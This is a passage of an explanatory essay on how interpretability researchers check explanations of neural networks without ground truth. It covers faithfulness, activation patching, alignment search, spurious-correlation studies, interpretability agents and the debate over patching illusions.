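# The ground-truth problem in interpretability: how to check an explanation of a model when the right answer is unknown

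## What it means to check an explanation of a neural network

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained model gets from its input to its output. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them gradually until the outputs are right. Researchers have built many methods for explaining the resulting networks, but the explanations from nearly all of these methods are hard to check because there is usually no ground truth, that is, no independently known correct answer to compare them with.

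Two methods of explaining the same neural network can give different results. For a network that detects cats in photographs, one method might indicate that the network relies on ears and whiskers, and another that it relies on eyes and tail. Both explanations are easy to understand and name features that cats have, so a reader cannot tell which is closer to what the network does. Routine checks can rule out some bad methods. For example, researchers can discard a method that gives the same result after they scramble the network's weights. But these checks cannot resolve a disagreement between two methods that both pass.

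The right explanation of a network can be unknown even when the whole network is open to inspection. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe a network that can learn to recognise objects and is defined in under 100 lines of code. Its makers can read every weight and compute every intermediate value, yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who can say how it tells a cat from a dog. The weights determine the network's answer for any photograph, but no line of the arithmetic is labelled "ear". To check the claim that the network tells cats from dogs by their ears, somebody must first work out which of the millions of numbers amount to using ears, and that translation is what is in dispute.

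At the other extreme, "this network recognises cats" is easy to read but gives almost no information. A useful explanation lies between these extremes, but a good one may not always exist. The essay *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) expresses only the hope that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values exists, with no guarantee that anyone will find it satisfying.

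### The basic terms, in a network of two numbers

In a toy version of the cat network's last steps, the network computes two numbers just before it answers. Pointed ears in the photograph add (2, 1) to these numbers, and a visible tail adds (−1, 2). The network then calculates a cat score, which is twice the first number plus the second, and answers "cat" if the score is above 2.

| The photograph shows | The two numbers | Cat score | Tail reading (twice the second number minus the first) |
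|---|---|---|---|
| ears and tail | (1, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| ears only | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| tail only | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The pair of numbers is an *activation*, the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. Ears and tail are *features*, properties of the input or of the computation that researchers think the network represents. The ears lie along a *direction*, the line through (2, 1), rather than in either number alone, and the tail lies along another direction. Some features may need several independent directions, which together span a *subspace*. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In this example, the circuit would be the earlier weights that encode the ears in the activation, plus the two weights that turn the activation into a score.

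The last column of the table shows why explanations go wrong so easily. Anyone can read the tail off this activation without error, but the tail never changes the score. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a chosen property off a network's activations, and a probe for tails would be perfectly accurate here. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the known failings of probes that they can detect information that a network encodes but does not use.

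A *causal test* checks whether the network uses what the explanation says it uses. The experimenter changes something inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A common variant, activation patching, replaces the activation with one from another input. In our example, the photograph with both ears and tail has an activation of (1, 3) and a score of 5. Subtracting the ears' contribution changes the activation to (−1, 2) and lowers the score to 0, and the network no longer answers "cat". Subtracting the tail's contribution instead leaves the score at 5. So "it goes by ears" passes the test and "it goes by the tail" fails. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does, and the ears explanation is faithful to this network.

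The example is artificial because its directions were already labelled. A layer of a large network computes thousands of numbers, and researchers aren't given a table of labels for its directions.

### Why a convincing explanation may still be wrong

An explanation can look right without describing how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper argues against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People can instead judge whether an explanation resembles the reasons they would have given themselves. A follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations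 with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model's answer was correct.

The cat network shows how this misleads. "Whiskers" sounds right because whiskers do distinguish cats, but that doesn't show that the network uses them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two things that people call ground truth: the features responsible for the correct label in the world, and the features that influence the model's prediction, which may include accidents of the training data. An explanation of a model should identify the second. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations against human-made answer labels, because a method must be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

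Networks do use reasons that people would not think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, collects several cases. Image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. People asked to judge that explanation would have rated it poorly, even though it was correct. Another case is a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. It learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves, instead of carrying digits as a person might. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

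An explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what the model relied on. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Unfaithful explanations do the most harm where the reasons themselves matter, such as when a judge takes one as the model's actual reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

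Researchers instead measure proxies for faithfulness, each of which rests on an assumption. One such assumption in Jacovi and Goldberg's survey of the literature is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. But Christoph Molnar points out in his textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that two models can make similar predictions from different features. Their explanations should then differ, and the check would penalise a method that explained both models correctly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), conclusions drawn from these proxies can still change with the task and the model, and how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem.

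Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and range of inputs.

### What an investigator may not know

The right answer can be unknown in several ways. An investigator may not know which property to look for, such as whether a network recognizes cats by their ears, their tails, or the sofas they tend to lie on. She may know the property but not where or in what form the network encodes it. Or she may not know what a correct explanation would be, and so be unable to recognize one. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

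Image models again provide an example where the property is known. Sharkey and colleagues cite research showing that these models rely more on texture than people do, recognising an elephant by its skin rather than its shape. This tells researchers what to look for, but not which activations represent the skin's texture or how later layers use it to identify an elephant.

A method can also find a location in a model without identifying the property represented there. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* examines methods that search a language model's activations for what the model knows, without any labelled examples of true and false statements. The searches returned classifiers that worked on the activations, but in several settings these tracked some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of entries from a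 large learned dictionary, also produce candidates whose meaning people must then work out.

Researchers sometimes know which rule a model's answers should follow but not where the network represents that rule. For example, the models in the benchmark *Pando* (2026) learned to follow a known decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, but the experimenters can't tell from the tree which activations represent which branch.

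The question of what would count as correct is the hardest of these, because part of the answer depends on the person asking. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, every method of explanation involves a choice of three things: the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. An explanation *e* then has an average error, which in simplified notation is

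L(*e*) = the average, over the chosen questions *q*, of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. No single explanation is correct for every purpose, on this view, but once someone has fixed the three choices, it is an objective matter which explanation has the lowest error.

The cat table shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose two explanations are allowed: the network answers "cat" when there are ears, or it answers "cat" when there is a tail. Each is scored by how many wrong predictions it makes. If every photograph has both features or neither, both explanations make no errors. If the photograph with ears only is added, the tail explanation makes an error. Some researchers think that a network runs one particular algorithm and that interpretability should recover it. They can accept all of this, because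 they also need questions that distinguish their algorithm from the alternatives.

### A ground truth needs a definition

Even with unlimited access and patience, an investigator would need to know precisely what she was looking for. When she says that certain numbers in a network represent a car, she is matching those numbers to the concept of a car, and the match can only be as exact as that concept. Modular addition made a good test case because mathematics defines both the task and the Fourier components of the solution exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of a car, let alone of an internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal.

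This requirement matters less for concrete targets such as ears. A few thousand labelled photographs can serve as the definition, and disputes about odd cases (a cat in a hat, a fox) will rarely change the result of the check. The requirement matters more for abstract targets such as knowledge or deception. Two researchers can find two different directions, each correct for a slightly different meaning of the word, and no experiment on the network will show which meaning they should have used.

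One way to define a correct explanation exactly is to choose a model simple enough to understand completely. For example, if a model just adds its inputs, then inputs of 4, 1 and 2 give 7, and each input's contribution is its own value. A method that scores inputs by their contribution should therefore return 4, 1 and 2, and if it returns anything else, the experimenter can see where it went wrong. Such tests are objective, unlike appeals to intuition. But a method that handles addition may fail on a real network, whose structure is more complicated and perhaps different in kind. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* also warns that hand-picking easily understood test cases may leave researchers with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expected.

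That worry extends well beyond toy models. Sharkey and colleagues divide work on networks' internals into two approaches. Some researchers start from a concept and look for the components that correspond to it. Others break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the descriptions. In both approaches, researchers have an idea of what a component does before they test it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims in interpretability be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. These are good standards for judging a claim once someone has made it.

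Automated hiring systems can apply rules that nobody has thought to test for. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual measures of bias cover only attributes that someone has listed in advance, such as gender, and gives examples that no such list would have contained. A hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer accepted only candidates with experience in computer programming. Applicants for a clerk's job were turned away unless they mentioned floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. Once someone suspects the floor-buffing rule, they can easily test it by adding the phrase to some applications, removing it from others, and comparing the results. Similarly, someone has to state what a network is doing before a causal test inside it can show whether they are right, and the unknown cases are those for which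 nobody has a statement to test.

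## What must be decided before a causal test can run

In the cat network, the causal test was easy to set up because the directions for ears and tail already had labels. In a language model, an experimenter has to make several decisions before changing any activations, and each decision limits what the test can find. The standard example is a task called indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, does this, and other researchers have studied the task since.

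### Patching one activation

Activation patching takes three runs of the model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out in this order:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a changed sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
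3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the one she saved from the clean run.

If the patch moves the model back towards "Mary", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

To put a number on this, the experimenter can use the raw scores, called logits, that a language model gives to every possible next word. Mary's logit minus John's logit is positive when the model prefers "Mary". The patch then gets a normalised score:

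(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5, so patching this component restored half of the lost preference for "Mary". A score of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result.

The experimenter then repeats the patch for every component of interest. These might be attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so testing every head takes 144 patches and shows which ones matter.

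### The choices behind the score

Before a causal test can run, someone must choose which behaviour to explain. Wang and colleagues chose this one partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives more practical reasons for the same choice. The answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), so success is easy to score, and researchers can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way. These are good reasons, but they favour behaviours that people can already describe exactly over ones like a tendency to flatter the user, which has no single correct next word.

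The choice of sentence pairs matters even more, because a patch can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to corrupt an indirect-object sentence. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, they trace different things:

| Corrupted sentence | What patching can trace |
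|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | the recipient's name and its position in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | the recipient's name, but not its position, which stays the same |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | whether any name appears twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | all the components relevant to the task |

The components that patching can locate depend on which two sentences are compared. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Replacing the second sentence with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the components that deal with the language instead. Patching cannot locate components that respond only to what both sentences share. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" cannot reveal a component that only registers that the answer should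 be a country.

Next, the experimenter chooses which parts of the network to patch. Wang and colleagues left out the MLPs, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, and ended with a circuit of 26 attention heads. They had found that the model still did the task well when they disabled any single MLP after the first. But it could no longer do the task when they disabled all of those MLPs together. The MLPs therefore contribute something, but searching only the attention heads could not show what.

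She also has to choose which way to patch. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results can differ. If the model needs two heads together, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one damages the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. GPT-2 small partly fits the second case. When researchers disable one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads take over part of its work, so the disabled head looks less important than it was.

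The experimenter must also decide what to put in place of the original activation. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, and they point out that later parts of the network may rely on an activation's usual average value. To disable a component, they instead replaced its activation with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary indirect-object sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which is a large part of what the model needs to solve the task.

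Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter by comparing two ways of corrupting a sentence: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word. On factual questions such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, but word swaps did not. On the indirect-object task, noise made one head look harmful, although earlier evidence showed that the head helps by flagging the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend word swaps.

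The measure also changes the result. Two heads in the circuit make the right answer less likely. With word swaps, Zhang and Nanda found both when they scored patches by logit difference, but only one when they scored them by the probability of the right answer. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but with either of these measures, no version of the test found more than one of the three main heads that copy the name.

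A sweep can still turn up things that nobody expected. Wang and colleagues found backup heads, and heads that work against the right answer, without looking for either. The sweep showed that these heads affect the task, but not why a network would have them. Wang and colleagues speculated that the opposing heads help the model hedge, but that idea did not come from the sweep.

### Testing an algorithm instead of a component

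An interchange intervention is the same operation as an activation patch, but it tests a more demanding prediction. The experimenter writes down an algorithm that might solve the task, including its intermediate steps, and guesses which part of the network represents each step. She then replaces one part's activations on one input with its activations on another, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the matching step were swapped in the algorithm.

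*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a puzzle called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the answer is True if (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), that is, if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, then compares the two results.

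In the base input (a, a, b, c), only the left pair matches, so the correct output is False. In the source input (a, b, c, c), only the right pair matches, so the correct output is also False. The experimenter copies the part of the network that supposedly holds "*w* = *x*" from the source run into the base run. If she is right about that part, the network now has "no match" for both pairs and should output True. This is a strong check because the network outputs False for both inputs without the intervention, so copying either output could not produce True.

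Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. It depends on the alignment map, the function that says which part of the activations stands for which variable. Geiger and colleagues show how a poor map can hide a correct algorithm. Their small network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only when both are 1. It computes two hidden numbers and answers True if their sum exceeds 1.8:

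| Input | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 |

Each hidden number mixes both inputs, as if someone had turned the axes of a graph by 20 degrees. If the first hidden number stood for the first input alone, copying it from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would make the network answer True. But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers False. If the experimenter turns the axes back before the swap, each new axis carries exactly one input and the swap works.

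Distributed alignment search automates the turning. It adjusts a rotation of the activations, little by little, until swaps along the new axes give the outputs that the algorithm predicts, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equality steps. A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. (These are the best of three runs, measured on training data.)

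Geiger and colleagues had to propose "*w* = *x*" before the search could find where the network holds it. The search can't fit the rotation until someone supplies an algorithm that predicts the result of each swap. A network could also solve the same puzzle by counting the matching pairs and answering True unless the count is one. A search for "*w* = *x*" in that network might return a low score, but it wouldn't reveal that the network was counting.

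Geiger and colleagues tried rival algorithms. One whose only inner variable was the identity of the first object scored about 0.5, which is chance on a True-or-False task. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the search found what looked like a perfect representation of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". This part of the network split almost perfectly into one piece for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, but the researchers learned this only because they had thought to check whether it could be storing just the two words.

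Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2022, applies the same logic to a whole hypothesis. The researcher states which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. She then replaces every activation with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if she is right. Suppose a head registers only whether the first or second name is repeated. Its activation from the sentence about Mary and John should then be interchangeable with its activation from "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". Parts that supposedly don't matter can get activations from any sentence. If the model's performance collapses after these replacements, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

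Heimersheim and Nanda classify causal scrubbing as confirmatory patching, in contrast to the exploratory sweeps that researchers use to get ideas. Before running a confirmatory test, a researcher needs a complete hypothesis and sentences that vary everything the hypothesis covers, which is more than exploration requires.

### How much automation removes

Computers can make some of these decisions. ACDC, an automated circuit-discovery program that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, chooses the components by pruning the network's connections, using causal tests to decide which ones to keep. Later methods estimate the importance of each connection with less computation. The user still supplies the task and the measure of success, so a search on the indirect-object task can only return a circuit for that task.

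Language-model agents go further, because they can propose explanations and design experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a task, 20 example prompts and the components of a known circuit. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses about what a component does and chose the next experiments. It often wrote new sentences for them, including some to check whether a head responded only to verbs of giving or also to other verbs. Its results also cast doubt on a published description of one head as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues followed up on 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

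However, the indirect-object task was a poor test of discovery because Claude had memorised the published circuit and could list its heads without running any experiment. The agent did use its evidence to some extent, since its accuracy dropped sharply once random values made up more than 70% of the experimental results. Smaller proportions of random values made little difference, possibly because the agent relied on memory or because patterns survived the noise.

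Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem with 84 small circuits built from known programs. Their agent received a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component it made observations, proposed a hypothesis, tested it with a causal intervention, and tried again if the test refuted it. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

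| Model | Correct role label for a component | Correct description of the task | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The agent failed more often when testing hypotheses than when forming them, either because it designed a test that missed part of its own claim or because it wrote code that crashed. In a hand-checked sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from the first three models followed from what the agent had observed. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, the agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly with Claude and only 1 with Gemini, which often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause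 of it.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described the tasks correctly about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network. An agent can often guess what a circuit computes from examples of its inputs and outputs, so a correct description of the task is weak evidence that the agent has found out how the network does it.

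Agents can therefore supply hypotheses, experiments and test sentences, but in both studies people chose the behaviour and gave the agents the circuit. An agent explaining a circuit for adding numbers has no reason to check whether the same model treats some customers worse than others.

### A shortcut that nobody suspects

An engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays might not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the usual explanation methods would reveal such a shortcut.

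They planted the shortcuts themselves by adding a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then checked that the networks relied on the signal. A network counted as flawed if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. Networks for which the share stayed below 10% for every signal and class counted as sound and were used for comparison.

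The experimenters tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer; TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on concepts that the user supplies; and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. When the experimenters knew about the tag and used tagged images, the heatmaps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to the correct explanation was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But heatmaps of networks that did not use the tag also resembled that explanation, at 0.46 to 0.61.

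To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from flawed and sound networks on images without it. They conclude that the heatmaps would not have alerted anyone, but their results are less clear. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the two kinds of network was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four heatmap methods, which they count as weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But the engineer has only one network, so she can't make this comparison. Even if its heatmaps look odd to her, they can't show her the tag, because the images don't contain it.

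Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group heard in advance about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
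|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores without a warning rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, so the explanations may have made them uneasy. But no unwarned group rejected the flawed model. The only median below 3, the middle of the scale, came from people who had both the warning and TCAV. That fits how TCAV works, since it can check for a tag only after someone supplies "tag" as a concept.

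In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that this underrates the explanations. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network is flawed. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks, and tested the classifier on networks that weren't used to train it. On simple images of shapes, it was right 72 to 83% of the time when given heatmaps and about 80 to 89% when given influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained information about the shortcut, often in a form that people couldn't see.

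This is good evidence that the explanations contain information. It is weaker evidence that they can expose an unknown shortcut, because Cardozo and colleagues trained each classifier on dozens of networks with the signal it had to detect. The engineer with the knee X-rays could build such a classifier only if she already suspected the tag.

### Inputs that can tell two explanations apart

A researcher with the right hypothesis also needs test inputs that can distinguish it from the alternatives. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model chose the masculine "el". Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice and wants to know whether the model is biased, meaning that it chose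 "el" because the person is a doctor.

Suppose also that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Then a neuron that detects doctors and a neuron that detects men are active on exactly the same sentences. The researcher can patch the neuron repeatedly and watch "el" appear and disappear, but as long as her sentences resemble the training data, every result will fit both explanations. This matters because only the doctor explanation implies bias.

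To tell the two explanations apart, she needs sentences that have only one of the two properties, such as "The doctor is a woman" and "The nurse is a man". A doctor neuron should be active only for the first, and a male neuron only for the second. But she would think to write these sentences only if she had already thought of both explanations.

A causal test can refute an explanation that someone has stated, but it can't supply a new one. Suppose the neuron doesn't activate on either of the researcher's new sentences. She now knows that it doesn't simply detect doctors or simply detect men. It might respond only to people who are both, or to stethoscopes, which neither sentence mentions. Once she has thought of either idea, she can test it in a few minutes.

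## Why a passed causal test leaves rival explanations standing

A patch can change a network's output as a hypothesis predicts even if the network does not normally work the way the hypothesis describes. The patch mixes parts of two activations, and no ordinary input may produce that mixture. The network's response to it may then have little to do with how the network usually reaches its answers.

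### A patch that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when an experimenter patches a direction instead of a whole component. Suppose a component's output consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The number *a* is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers don't use it. The number *b* is 0 for every input, but any other value would affect later layers. The concept therefore never affects the rest of the network through either number.

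The experimenter takes a source input with the concept, whose activation is (1, 0), and a base input without it, whose activation is (−1, 0). She patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2:

1. The source activation extends 1/√2 along the diagonal, and the base activation extends −1/√2.
2. The difference is √2, so she moves the base activation by √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1).
3. The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

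Now *b* is 1 and the output changes, so the diagonal seems to control the concept. But if she patches *a* alone, or replaces both numbers at once, she gets (1, 0) and the output stays the same. If she patches *b* alone, nothing changes. The diagonal patch changes the output only because it uses the difference in *a* to push *b* away from 0, and *b* is 0 for every real input.

Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *a* causally disconnected and a direction like *b* dormant. Language models can contain many such pairs. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers, then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on later computation.

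To see whether this happens in practice, Makelov and colleagues returned to the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the names (whether the recipient comes first or second). They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

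| What they patched | Preference removed | Preference removed without the disconnected part | Answers flipped by the full patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | – | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when they took out the part of the direction that doesn't change the output of the later weights. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar check, which took out the part that doesn't affect the main name-copying heads. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't contain anything learned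 about names, and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, a patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This may explain why other researchers found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one layer's weights, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit does nearly the same thing as a patch along one direction, so it can succeed by activating a dormant route. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

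### Whether the unused route is an illusion

Several inventors of distributed alignment search object to calling these directions illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) examine a small network that Makelov and colleagues built to illustrate the problem. The network returns the number it is given. It first computes *a* and *c*, both copies of the input, and *b*, which is always 0. Its output is 2*b* + *c*, so the signal seems to travel through *c*.

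This is what happens when an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

| Patched direction | (*a*, *b*, *c*) after the patch | Output | Output without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | – |
| *c* | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 |
| the diagonal between *a* and *b* | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 |

Makelov and colleagues treat *c* as the real route and the diagonal as the illusory one. But Wu and colleagues show that *c* itself fails the test for an illusion, because it keeps only 20% of its effect (a rise from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5). Raising *c* by 2 while lowering *b* by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of *c*'s own direction counts as disconnected, and the test trims it. By the same calculation, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and looks less illusory than *c*. These figures depend on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than it was. If the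 experimenter rescales it to length 1, both patches recover their full effect, so the test can't separate the two routes in this network either way.

She also can't dismiss the diagonal because its patch creates an abnormal activation, since patching the working route gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in this small network, because describing it with rotated axes makes the diagonal the working route.

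Wu and colleagues also think that the GPT-2 result is too weak to need explaining. The patch in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. They point out that measuring the strength of a preference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so a part that consistently removes half of the preference matters, and three such parts together would reliably change the answer.

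The experiment on facts has a clearer weakness, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the indirect-object task.

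The two teams agree about where GPT-2 small keeps the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP. The teams disagree about what the direction in the MLP is, although both accounts predict the same patching results. It may be an accident of geometry in a layer that plays no part in the task, or the MLP may contain two signals that normally cancel out, which the patch separated.

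Makelov and colleagues prefer the first account because it seems unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, though they acknowledge that some heads in language models do counteract each other. Their best evidence is the experiment with random weights. If such a direction exists whatever the weights are, finding one reveals little about what the MLP learned. But they admit that it is hard to define the "true" explanation that would make the other one an illusion.

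### Matching any network to any algorithm

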